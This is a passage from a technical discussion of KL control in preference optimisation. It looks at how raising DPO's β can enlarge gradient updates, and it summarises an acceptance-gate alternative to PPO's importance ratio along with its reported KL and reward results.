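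There is a further difficulty with the direction of the correction. The slow rule raises β when KL is too high, as Ziegler's does. Yet Chai also warns that a high β enlarges DPO's updates and causes drift. Both can be true at different stages. A higher β brings DPO's eventual optimum closer to the reference model, but the size of each gradient is proportional to

β·σ(−β·M)

where σ is the sigmoid function and M is how much the policy has raised the log odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. Raising β makes this expression larger until β·M reaches about 1.28. At β = 0.1, that corresponds to a margin of nearly 13 nats. In a short run, where margins are small, the controller might therefore respond to excessive KL by increasing the force that caused it. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales gradients, would weaken this effect, so only measurements of KL during training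 could settle the question.

*Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities with a smooth function between 0 and 1, called an acceptance gate. In the version for language models, the gate depends on both the previous policy and the reference model, so it reduces the influence of samples that have moved too far from either. It works on individual samples and does not adjust a coefficient to bring average KL to a chosen value.

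In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and three seeds, Sun and colleagues report a KL from the reference model 16% lower than PPO's and 53% lower than GRPO's. They also report 14.8% more reward than PPO, but that percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on the arbitrary zero of the reward model's scale. Higher reward at a lower KL is an improvement on any scale. It means either that less of the policy's divergence was drift or that PPO was further from its own optimum.
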